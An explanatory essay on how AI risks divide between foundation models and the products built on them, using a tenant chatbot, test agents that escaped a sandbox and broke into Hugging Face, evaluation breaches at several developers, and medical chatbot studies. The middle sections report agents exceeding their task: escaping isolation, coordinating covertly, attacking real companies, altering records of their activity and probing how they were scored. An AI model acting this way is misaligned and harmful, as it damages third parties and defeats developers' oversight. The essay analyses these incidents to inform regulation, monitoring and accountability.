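# Upstream and application-specific AI risks, and safety measures that address both

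## Risks from models, risks from applications, and measures that span both

A foundation model is an AI model that a developer trains on broad data, such as text from across the public web, and that others can use as the base for many applications. The language models behind ChatGPT are the best-known examples. The same model may be used in a customer-service line, a coding tool and a tutoring programme at once. An *upstream risk* arises from how the developer trains, tests, secures or releases the model, regardless of what others build on it. For example, a model that can coach a novice through making a weapon poses that risk even before it has any customers. An *application-specific risk* exists only with a particular product, setting, set of permissions or group of users. An *inherited fault* is a weakness of the model that passes into the products others build on it.

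The distinction between model risks and application risks matters because the organisation that could remove a danger is often not the one that encounters it. Many harms come from both the model and the application, as the example of an ordinary product shows.

### One product, from training data to user

In a hypothetical but realistic case, a city council puts a chatbot on its website to answer tenants' questions about housing law. Data suppliers crawl web pages and license archives, and the text they collect includes outdated versions of the housing rules and a good deal of law from other countries. Other companies supply the chips. A model developer trains a foundation model on the text, tests it and sells access to it. A cloud company hosts the model on its own machines. A small legal-technology firm, known as a modifier, fine-tunes the model by training it further on a few thousand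 legal questions and answers. An application developer turns the result into a chatbot by writing its standing instructions, connecting it to the council's leaflets and deciding what appears on the screen. The council is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. The user is a tenant who has received an eviction notice and wants to know how long she has to reply.

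Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, list much the same actors and call them the AI value chain. Older AI products rarely involved so many. The builder of a single-purpose system, such as one for scoring loan applicants, knew its purpose from the start and often worked alongside the customer, so both could foresee the likely harms. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the empirical record of who supplies whom in the newer chains as relatively underdeveloped.

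Suppose the chatbot tells the tenant she has 28 days when she has 14, and she loses her home. Part of the fault lies in the model. Language models produce fluent but false statements, and this one reproduced an outdated rule. A recipe app built on the same model would have the same weakness, but an error there might only spoil a meal. The rest of the fault lies in the application. Its developer let the chatbot compose an answer when it could have displayed the council's leaflet, and the council offered the chatbot to people with legal deadlines without giving them a number for a human adviser. Correcting the fault in either the model or the application would probably have let her keep her home.

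Now suppose the answer was right, but the application stores every conversation where the council's enforcement staff can read it. The tenant mentions a lodger she never declared, and a week later an inspector visits. The model worked correctly, and no test of it would have revealed the problem, because the fault was entirely in a storage setting and a set of permissions.

A thief could also copy the model's weights from the developer's servers and use them to write malicious software. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and they are most of what anyone needs to run the model. The council would not be involved and could do nothing to prevent it.

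Wang and colleagues put most weight on the mixed cases. They argue that concrete harms may appear only when a model is combined with its context of use, so evaluating the model alone will miss them. Their example is California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause or materially enable "critical harm". The argument seems right about eviction deadlines but less so about the bill. Critical harm there meant disasters such as mass-casualty weapons, and that risk depends in large part on what the model can do for someone determined to cause harm. Wang and colleagues partly concede this. They accept rules on the technology itself as a last resort, when rules on its uses would be impractical, when the danger is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and when the rule would do more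 good than harm.

### Where the distinction comes from

The split between model and application reflects a split between two professions. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes it from the standpoint of the older one, safety engineering, which developed around 1950 in response to the dangers of space flight and some military equipment. A safety engineer starts from a hazard, a situation that could lead to harm, such as a syringe pump delivering a drug at the wrong rate. She then works back to the faults that could cause it, such as a sticking valve, and adds controls until the remaining risk is acceptable.

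McDermid and colleagues use the term "downstream safety" for safety work done on a particular product in a particular place. Their example is a humanoid robot, whose hazards and remedies depend on where it is used. In a care home it may have to work close to frail people who move unpredictably, so the engineers limit the force it can apply and concentrate on the integrity of its control software. In a factory the people in danger are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they come near.

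McDermid and colleagues use the term "upstream safety" for work on the most advanced foundation models, which begins with what a model can do. Around the AI summits in Britain and South Korea, 16 developers agreed to publish safety frameworks. Google DeepMind's framework had thresholds for capabilities such as a model acquiring the resources to run extra copies of itself or fully automating a cyberattack. Developers look for such capabilities through testing and red-teaming, in which experts try to make the model misbehave. Safety engineers don't consider a capability a hazard in itself, because the same autonomy could be used to steal computing time, search for signs of cancer or generate pictures of cats. McDermid and colleagues add that a Chinese governance framework also separates the risks inherent in AI from the risks of its applications.

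The two professions are used to very different failure rates. A downstream target for unsafe failures might be one per million hours of operation, or fewer. When McDermid and colleagues wrote, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) were succeeding in tens of percent of attempts in developers' evaluations. Although that rate looks far from acceptable, they decline to call it unacceptable, because that depends on how the model is used, and the frameworks contained little about use.

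Certifying a foundation model once, to save each application developer the work, can hardly establish whether the council's chatbot is safe. The car industry has tried something similar with ISO 26262, its functional-safety standard, which lets engineers analyse a component without knowing which vehicle it will go into. One of the three authors advised on such a component, a flat electric motor. A manufacturer might fit one to each wheel, fit one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel, or use it only for the rear wheels. Covering all these arrangements was more complex than analysing one actual design, and a foundation model has far more possible uses than a motor.

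The application developer has the opposite problem. Analyzing downstream risks requires seeing the model's design, but the application developer has only a connection to someone else's model and whatever documents the model developer chose to publish. This is why McDermid and colleagues are interested in a joint safety argument, in which evidence about the model supports claims about the application.

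Safety engineering also has the concept of a *common-cause failure*, which AI developers have particular reason to borrow. It occurs when several systems or safeguards fail together because they share an underlying cause, as when one flood disables both the main pump and the back-up. Engineers use a separate term, common mode failure, for systems that fail in the same way at the same time, as two copies of one program would. A common cause makes redundancy less effective. Two safeguards that each miss one bad answer in a hundred will both miss only one in ten thousand if they fail independently, but may both miss as many as one in a hundred if they fail for the same reason.

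Suppose the chatbot's developer adds a second model to check the first model's answers. If both learned from the same web pages, the checker may well accept the superseded 28-day rule for the same reason the chatbot produced it. McDermid and colleagues expect similar limitations in any two models with the same training data, and they have the same concern about safeguards that run on an adapted copy of the model they protect. They argue from engineering principle and offer no measurements, so how strongly such failures are correlated in practice is an empirical question.

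### Three meanings of "systemic"

If neither the model nor the application can provide all the protection needed, some has to come from elsewhere, and people tend to call this "systemic" protection. The word "systemic" has at least three meanings in AI policy, which differ on where the model belongs.

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), uses "systemic AI safety" to mean understanding and reducing the wider social risks of deploying AI, beyond the capabilities of individual models. The aim is to protect the settings that adopt AI, such as hospitals, markets and schools. The institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* uses misinformation to illustrate which research is in scope for a grant. A researcher could apply to study how to build trust in legitimate digital content even while AI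 outputs stay unreliable, which is a systems-focused approach, but not to look for ways of fine-tuning a model to make its outputs more factual, which is a model-focused one.

The programme's funding was modest. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced it at the AI Seoul Summit on 22 May 2024 with up to £8.5 million in funding, according to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*. The first phase opened that October and offered £4 million for around 20 projects, with up to £200,000 for each, according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. Reviewers shortlisted 82 of more than 300 applications, and the AI Security Institute announced 20 awards on 3 April 2025.

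The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists grants for a mix of projects. Carl Macrae of the University of Nottingham received one to develop ways of investigating and learning from systemic AI incidents. The Health and Safety Executive's research centre and a partner received another for work on AI in high-hazard workplaces. A team at Coventry University set out to study the risks of using AI-generated data to develop autonomous vehicles. That problem is at the data end of the chain, so in practice the institute does not keep strictly to its own boundary. These were seed grants for early research, and the list is not evidence that any resulting measure reduces harm. The institute continued in this direction in May 2025, when *Our Research Agenda* added societal resilience as a new activity. The agenda lists dangers to track, including widespread overreliance on AI and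 markets that become unstable when many AI agents (systems that act through tools with limited supervision) interact.

In the EU AI Act, "systemic risk" is a legal term for a risk that comes from the model itself. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most capable foundation models, which the Act calls general-purpose models. It must also have a significant effect on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and be able to spread at scale along the value chain. The resulting duties fall on the developer that placed the model on the market, which the Act calls the provider. A developer that makes its model more factual may therefore be reducing systemic risk as the Act defines it, but the British institute would not have funded that work as systemic safety.

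A *systemic intervention* is a safety measure that acts on several points of the value chain, or on the institutions around it, and so does not depend on one model or one application being safe. It may well include duties on model developers. In the tenant's case, one such measure could be a rule that lets a court accept a late reply from someone who relied on wrong official advice. The rule would protect her whichever model the council had bought, and it would also protect a neighbour who got the same wrong date from a printed leaflet. Another could be a channel through which the council reports the error to the application developer, the model developer and other councils. Neither measure settles who is responsible, because the court rule takes effect only after the mistake, and somebody has to run the reporting channel and act on the reports.

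### Who should answer for a harm

The tenant's lawyer will have trouble finding anyone to blame. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty *the problem of many hands*. He argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. In 1996 the philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to software as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were accepting bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting software companies own their products without being held responsible for them. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies the four barriers to machine learning, which it argues raises new difficulties for accountability.

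The people behind a chatbot work for separate companies, often in several countries, with little but contracts to connect them, whereas Thompson's officials all worked for one government and an inquiry could question them together. In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh use "accountability horizon" to mean the point along the chain past which a participant can no longer see. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus, in a study of the same year, interviewed 27 AI engineers and found that they often did not regard questions of harm as theirs to address. Because software is built in modules and each engineer works on one, the ethical questions seem to belong to whoever comes before or after.

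*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the user at the end of a supply chain may never hear of a risk. Suppliers may withhold what they know, most likely for commercial reasons. They may not know that they have created a risk. Or the risk may come from the way several suppliers' parts interact, and appear only once someone uses the system. A duty to disclose would help with the first problem but not the other two, because suppliers can't disclose a risk they haven't yet seen.

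Courts have a related difficulty. Roughly, American product law holds a component's supplier liable only if the component itself is defective or the supplier took a substantial part in building it into the product. Wang and colleagues point out that this rule assumes the component can still be distinguished from the product. Once the legal-technology firm has fine-tuned the model and the application developer has added instructions and leaflets, nobody can separate the model developer's share of the chatbot from the rest.

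Lawyers and philosophers have several tests for dividing responsibility in such cases, and different tests can assign it to different people. One test is who could have changed the thing that went wrong. The council could have switched the chatbot off, and the application developer could have confined it to the leaflets. The model developer's control depends on its earlier decision about how to release the model. If it keeps the model on its own servers, it can still correct or withdraw the model. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* that a developer that publishes the weights for anyone to download can no longer retire the systems others build with them. It would be odd to excuse the developer on those grounds, because it had full control over the decision to publish.

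In their voluntary guidance profile, Barrett and colleagues assign risk-management tasks mainly by knowledge and capability. An organisation should take on the tasks for which it has enough information or capability to do something useful, or substantially more than others in the chain. So the model developer tests for dangerous capabilities and tells its customers what they need to know, while application developers and deployers study their own setting and report serious faults back up the chain. The rule also covers organisations with the opportunity to develop the capability, so that a company can't escape a duty by not investigating.

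Foreseeability limits most legal liability. Wang and colleagues observe that nobody holds telephone makers liable for crimes that people plan by phone. A developer that cannot foresee most uses of its model will want the same treatment. Whether a harm was foreseeable depends heavily on how it is described. The developer could not have foreseen this tenant and this deadline, but it could certainly have foreseen that members of the public would ask its model legal questions and that some of the answers would be false.

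Another old idea is that whoever benefits from an activity should bear its costs. The council saves on staff, the application developer has its contract, and the model developer earns a little from each conversation, but across a great many products. Wang and colleagues refuse to exempt upstream providers from responsibility, partly because these providers are few, have immense market power and control components that everyone downstream relies on. Knowing who benefits seems more useful for deciding who should pay for harm than for identifying who could have prevented it.

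The last test is who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For a single chatbot, that seems to be the application developer, because displaying the leaflet might take a few days' work, while stopping a language model from ever producing a falsehood is a research problem. The answer can change when many application developers use the same model. In an invented example, if a thousand of them each spend £10,000 guarding against the same inherited fault, a £2 million repair by the model developer would have been cheaper than the £10 million they spend in total.

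*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* combines several of these tests, and would allocate responsibility by each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm. That leaves four questions for any actual incident. Did the hazard arise in the model, in the application, or only from combining the two? Who could have seen it, with the information they had or could have obtained? Who could have prevented it, and how burdensome would that have been? Which measure would have worked regardless of the model or application? A lawsuit will seldom reach the last question, because a court needs a defendant, and the party best able to provide protection may have done nothing wrong.

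## OpenAI's test agents and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not instructed the agents to attack anyone and took more than a week to realise that they had. The agents were not part of any product and had no customers, so this is an unusually clear example of a risk that only the model developer controls.

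### How the attack unfolded

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack software. In each task, the model must use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Developers use tests like this to learn how dangerous a model could be, so OpenAI ran it without the filters that stop its public models from helping with cyberattacks. OpenAI relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to contain the agents. They had no direct internet connection but could install software from an internal package server.

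The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff from METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, spent six days at OpenAI's offices with a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Many of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had impossible tasks, because the weakness in question gave no way into the program. On 8 July one of them used the package server to post a request for help, and others found it. Over the next five days roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

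The impossible tasks seem to have been an important trigger. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

The agents reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package server. They then found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the web and used them, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to get in. According to OpenAI's technical report, between 10 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of the machines that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level control of a connected cluster of servers, saw limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used four accounts on other online services, as OpenAI (2026) had disclosed in an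 update to its first public statement. Most of the activity came from agents running on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and a smaller part came from agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI and METR explain the attack somewhat differently. In July OpenAI said the models were searching for the test's solutions. In August it still called this a primary driver, but also described the agents' reasoning about how the test was scored. METR's investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents had found a way to generate valid flags within hours, but they had read the published ExploitGym paper and assumed the scorer would reject flags obtained by the wrong method. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so they could have submitted their flags on the first day, and breaking into Hugging Face gained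 them nothing. METR's explanation fits the sequence of events better. It also matters for prevention, because securing the answers would not have removed the agents' reason to attack.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion first, contained it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's security staff to suspicious activity on their own research network, where agents had gained administrator access to a cluster. The staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. When they contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, the company had already cancelled two of those credentials while responding to the intrusion. OpenAI made its role public the following day.

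OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop this. Agents in training runs began leaving each other messages on the same server on 12 May, and later that month an internal team saw an agent using the message board and other instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an earlier ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that it could continue. A week later the agents' activity crashed the server. Security staff repaired it, and OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders in charge of the repair did not know about the message board, although colleagues had seen it in both May and June, which suggests that the problem of many hands can arise inside a single company too.

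Most of this earlier history comes from OpenAI's own account. The company limited METR's inquiry to 26 June through 13 July and excluded OpenAI's internal investigation process. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR states that, except where marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR took no payment, but its staff acknowledge they were aware that they might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in.

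### Why it counts as an upstream risk

The council and the application developer could both have protected the tenant. Here, the harm came from OpenAI's own testing before release, so there was no application to redesign and no deployer to train its staff or read the warnings.

The model and its setting both contributed, as they often do in products. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and that training had rewarded some of the cheating. It suspects that the communication began as a side effect of teaching agents to work together on shared tasks. The setting included impossible tasks, a shared server and very long periods of computation. OpenAI controlled both the model and the setting, which makes responsibility much easier to assign than in a commercial product, where different companies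 might control each.

OpenAI's tests after the attack suggest that its ordinary product safeguards would have helped a great deal. In a new evaluation, running the model with ChatGPT's production software and standing instructions could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also estimates that monitoring the model's chain of thought, the working text it generates before acting, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but this monitoring was not running on the tests that led to the attack. Both findings are retrospective, and OpenAI had by then improved its monitors knowing what to look for, so they probably overstate how well the safeguards would have worked. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, as the June alert showed. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless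 they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Other companies could have made the attack harder. The maker of the package server's software could have found its flaws sooner, and Hugging Face could have found the flaws in its own systems sooner, though its detection did cut the intrusion short. But any online business needs these defences against human criminals. Making Hugging Face responsible for preventing an attack that came from OpenAI's experiment would put the burden on the party that knew least about the experiment.

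### The breaches at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems. These runs affected three organisations, and the earliest dated from April. The tests ran in an environment supplied by Irregular, a company that builds and runs security tests for AI developers. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

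In four of the runs, Claude attacked a real company whose domain name matched the fictional target's, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, it uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems installed and ran it within about an hour. In the last run, it scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

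Meta's case became public in early August. Fortune (2026) reported that Irregular had accidentally given one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model then exploited a security flaw at another company. Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May during a test run by Irregular, according to a press report quoted by the blogger Simon Willison (2026). OpenAI also disclosed two incidents, separate from the Hugging Face attack, in tests run by outside evaluators.

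| Developer | Who ran the test | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI | Escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face |
| OpenAI | Irregular | Exploited a real website that shared a fictional target's name |
| OpenAI | AI Security Institute | Made unusual data transfers; the institute found no harm |
| Anthropic | Irregular | Broke into three organisations |
| Meta | Irregular | Broke into one company |
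| Google | Irregular | Broke into three companies |

ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* attributed all the incidents revealed so far to Irregular's test environment, but this is wrong for the Hugging Face attack. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) correctly distinguished the cases. Configuration errors made the incidents at Anthropic and Meta possible, whereas OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown flaw to get out of their test environment.

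Irregular maintains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its customers' disclosures all concern one underlying issue, which came from a single evaluation scenario. Irregular had invented a company name for the scenario and failed to notice that a real domain matched it. This explains the first of Anthropic's incidents and, apparently, OpenAI's breach at Irregular. It cannot explain all the incidents, because Anthropic states that each of its three involved a different fictional scenario. The common factor in those three was the open internet connection.

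Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected to Irregular's account in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident," he said. Safety engineers would agree, since they define a common-cause failure as several failures with a shared cause. In that sense, Irregular's environment was a common cause of the breaches at Anthropic and Meta and of one of OpenAI's. Google's probably belongs with them, although the fact that Irregular ran the test does not establish that the same fault was responsible. Irregular had nothing to do with the attack on Hugging Face.

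The models' behaviour may also have had a common cause. OpenAI and Anthropic both test models without the full safeguards that customers get, and both found models persisting when they should have stopped. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three Claude models, recognised that it was attacking real systems and continued, while the newest stopped once it identified its target as real. In July Anthropic judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which means making a model pursue what its developer intends. Anthropic later conceded that its pre-release auditing had not warned it of misalignment this severe, so the July judgement seems to have understated the alignment problem. Similar training methods might explain why different companies' models behave alike, but six separate runs at one developer and a swarm of agents at another are too little evidence to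 tell.

Irregular emphasises that the breaches were rare, occurring in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Because it runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, often within two or three days, breaches will eventually occur even at that rate.

### The case for regulating development

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues made an influential case for regulating the most capable models from the development stage. They argued that these models create three problems: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go undetected; deployed models are hard to keep safe, partly because users find ways around safeguards; and capabilities can spread quickly once somebody publishes, steals or reproduces a model. They proposed that governments set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and enforce compliance, possibly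 by requiring licences to deploy the most capable models and perhaps to develop them. The standards would include testing models for dangerous capabilities and letting outside experts examine them.

The attack on Hugging Face fits the concern about unexpected capabilities. OpenAI knew that its models could attack software, because it was measuring that ability, but it had not foreseen that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents would find one another and divide up the work. The concerns about deployment and spread hardly apply, because the main model had no outside users and OpenAI still controlled its weights, which it locked away within days of tracing the attack.

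The proposed remedies fit this incident less well. A deployment licence would not have covered a model that OpenAI never planned to deploy. OpenAI was already testing for dangerous capabilities, and the attack began during that testing. Irregular was providing outside scrutiny, but its environment exposed more organisations to attack. A rule that only required more testing could have led to more breaches.

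A more useful rule would govern how developers run dangerous tests. It could require them to check that the test environment is isolated before starting, monitor the agents throughout and give a named person the authority to stop the test. It would have to apply to outside evaluators too. Anderljung and colleagues' framework could include such a rule, but the rule would shift the emphasis from the decision to release a model to what happens in the laboratory beforehand. The EU AI Act already places some duties on the developers of the most capable models.

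The attack meets most of Wang and colleagues' conditions for regulating the technology itself. There was no particular use of the technology to regulate, and OpenAI's own account leaves little doubt that its models were responsible. The attack's severity is more debatable, because the known damage at Hugging Face was limited. The case for regulation therefore depends on how much weight to give to what such agents might gain access to next time.

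A regulator may also be unable to do this job in practice. To reconstruct less than a week of activity, METR's team used about 1,300 agent transcripts and roughly $400,000 worth of free access to AI models, and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. Few public bodies could do that routinely. A regulator could more easily check whether monitoring was switched on and whether anyone had the power to halt a run, which were the things that went wrong in June and July.

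### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He claims unfair competition under a state law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, alleging that OpenAI misled the public about how safe its products were. He also claims public nuisance, a legal concept for conduct that endangers the community at large, alleging that OpenAI developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Bonta wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up the profits from its allegedly risky practices. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* adds that the state is seeking monetary damages.

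A public nuisance claim fits an upstream harm fairly well because it does not depend on a defective product or an injured customer. Much of the argument will likely be about foreseeability. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI could reply that nobody predicted that this chain of flaws would lead to Hugging Face. That reply is weaker for the period after 27 June, when OpenAI's own responders linked an ExploitGym run to agents using the package server as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network.

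The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than the company had disclosed publicly, according to NPR. The figure is hard to interpret without a definition of losing control, since opening a forbidden web page and breaking into a company might each count as one incident.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI developer has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports, strengthened safeguards and the company's engagement with the attorney general's office. He is right that other developers' models also broke into real systems. But a problem shared by the whole industry is a better argument for a general rule than for excusing one company, and in the other developers' reported cases the models did not have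 to break out of a sandbox first. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to children and other ChatGPT users, but those suits raise separate questions about products. As of 17 November, the day after California filed its suit, no court had ruled on either of its claims.

### Reporting as a safeguard

Much of what is known about the 2026 breaches came from companies telling each other and the public, although the figure of 80 emerged only through a state investigation that included a subpoena in September. The companies' reporting worked as a systemic intervention. Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July put it in contact with OpenAI, and the two companies could then match the stolen credentials. OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic to begin its review on 23 July. Anthropic told Irregular what it had found on 27 July, and on 29 July Irregular notified OpenAI of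 a separate breach involving OpenAI's models. Meta's disclosure followed about a week later. These reports were useful regardless of which company's model was responsible and whether the model had broken out or found the connection open.

They were also late. Anthropic's earliest breach dated from April, and Google's three dated from May. If someone had noticed the first breach and reported it immediately, Irregular might have closed the connection before other developers' models used it.

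The most basic kind of report is notice to the organisation under attack. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected anything, so until Anthropic contacted them they had no reason to change their passwords or look for further damage. Irregular says that the affected parties have been told, but The Record's reporter pointed out that the company never gave a total number of incidents, and that neither Irregular nor its customers had said publicly whether they had informed regulators. The AI Security Institute disclosed more about its own case, naming the models, counting the incidents, giving the times of detection and committing to an independent review.

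California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law defines these incidents narrowly, counting loss of control of a model or theft of its weights only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law reserves that term for events on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage.

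The attack on Hugging Face fell far below those thresholds. It might fall under another category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, because some agents tried to alter the records of their own activity. But the deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and lawyers could argue for a long time about whether it did. Even if an incident clearly met the definition, the bill would require the developer to tell the state but not the victim. Such reports are exempt from public-records requests, so other developers would have to wait for an anonymised annual summary.

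Investors are another possible audience, since companies listed in the United States must disclose important risks to them. To test how much these disclosures reveal, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases with 18,229 filings by 328 companies to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. Two AI models sorted the incidents and the risks in the filings into the same 24 types, and human coders checked samples. For 1,901 incidents, the company had filings from both before and after. In half of those cases, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 cases, or 1.7%.

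Companies may have disclosed some of the other 98% elsewhere, because Allmendinger and colleagues counted only reports in securities filings. A company that had told the victim, a regulator and the newspapers would still count as not having reported. Their sample also leaves out privately held developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and therefore most of the disclosures described above. The databases depend largely on press coverage, so incidents that never became public are missing. The study still shows that filings written for investors are a poor substitute for incident reports. It also found that companies had warned of the relevant type of risk before 58% of incidents when they supplied the AI system, but before only 24% when they used it.

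Software security has a longer tradition of sharing this kind of information, and Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed adapting it to AI in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They proposed a standard form for outside researchers to report flaws in AI systems, and disclosure programmes in which developers protect researchers acting in good faith from legal action. They also called for shared infrastructure to pass each report to everyone it might affect. Of these proposals, the shared infrastructure would have helped most with the Irregular breaches, because a single report about the open connection could have reached all of the company's customers at once.

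The proposal would have done much less about the attack on Hugging Face. Outside researchers can only report flaws in systems they can use, and nobody outside OpenAI could use its internal research model. The people in a position to report the message board in May worked for OpenAI.

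## Medical chatbots and medical transcription

OpenAI's test agents caused damage before anyone had built a product on the model. In healthcare, patients usually encounter a foundation model through a product, and the model's developer seldom learns what happens to those patients. Two uses have spread quickly: people ask chatbots about their symptoms, and doctors use AI tools that record consultations and write the notes.

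### Advice to the public

Surveys suggest that one in six American adults consults a chatbot about health at least once a month. In a randomised study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether this helps. The study appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios that a person might face at home. In one, a 20-year-old student develops a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. The doctors agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, using a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Bean and colleagues then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly divided them into four groups. Three groups consulted a chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or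 Cohere's Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

Given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

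The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, partly because people left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opening messages lacked information the model needed, and only seven of those 16 users supplied more later. Even when a model suggested a correct condition, people often failed to act on it. The models offered an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were barely better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

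The models themselves caused some of the failures. For example, two users sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a bleed around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Ordinary tests of a model can't reveal most of this, because an exam question already contains the symptoms that matter, and the tester marks the model's answer rather than what a person decides to do after reading it. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 relevant questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right.

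They also tried replacing the participants with language models instructed to act as patients. These simulated patients did better than real people, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. Their results were only weakly related to real participants' choices about what to do, and unrelated to how well real participants identified conditions. The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose the wrong one.

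The hazard therefore came mainly from combining a model with people who didn't know which details mattered. It still isn't specific to one product, since the participants used a plain chat window that the researchers had set up. A model developer could run the same kind of test before release, if it recruited real people, and could train the model to ask about missing symptoms as a doctor would. An application developer could get some of the same benefit by asking users a fixed set of questions before the conversation starts.

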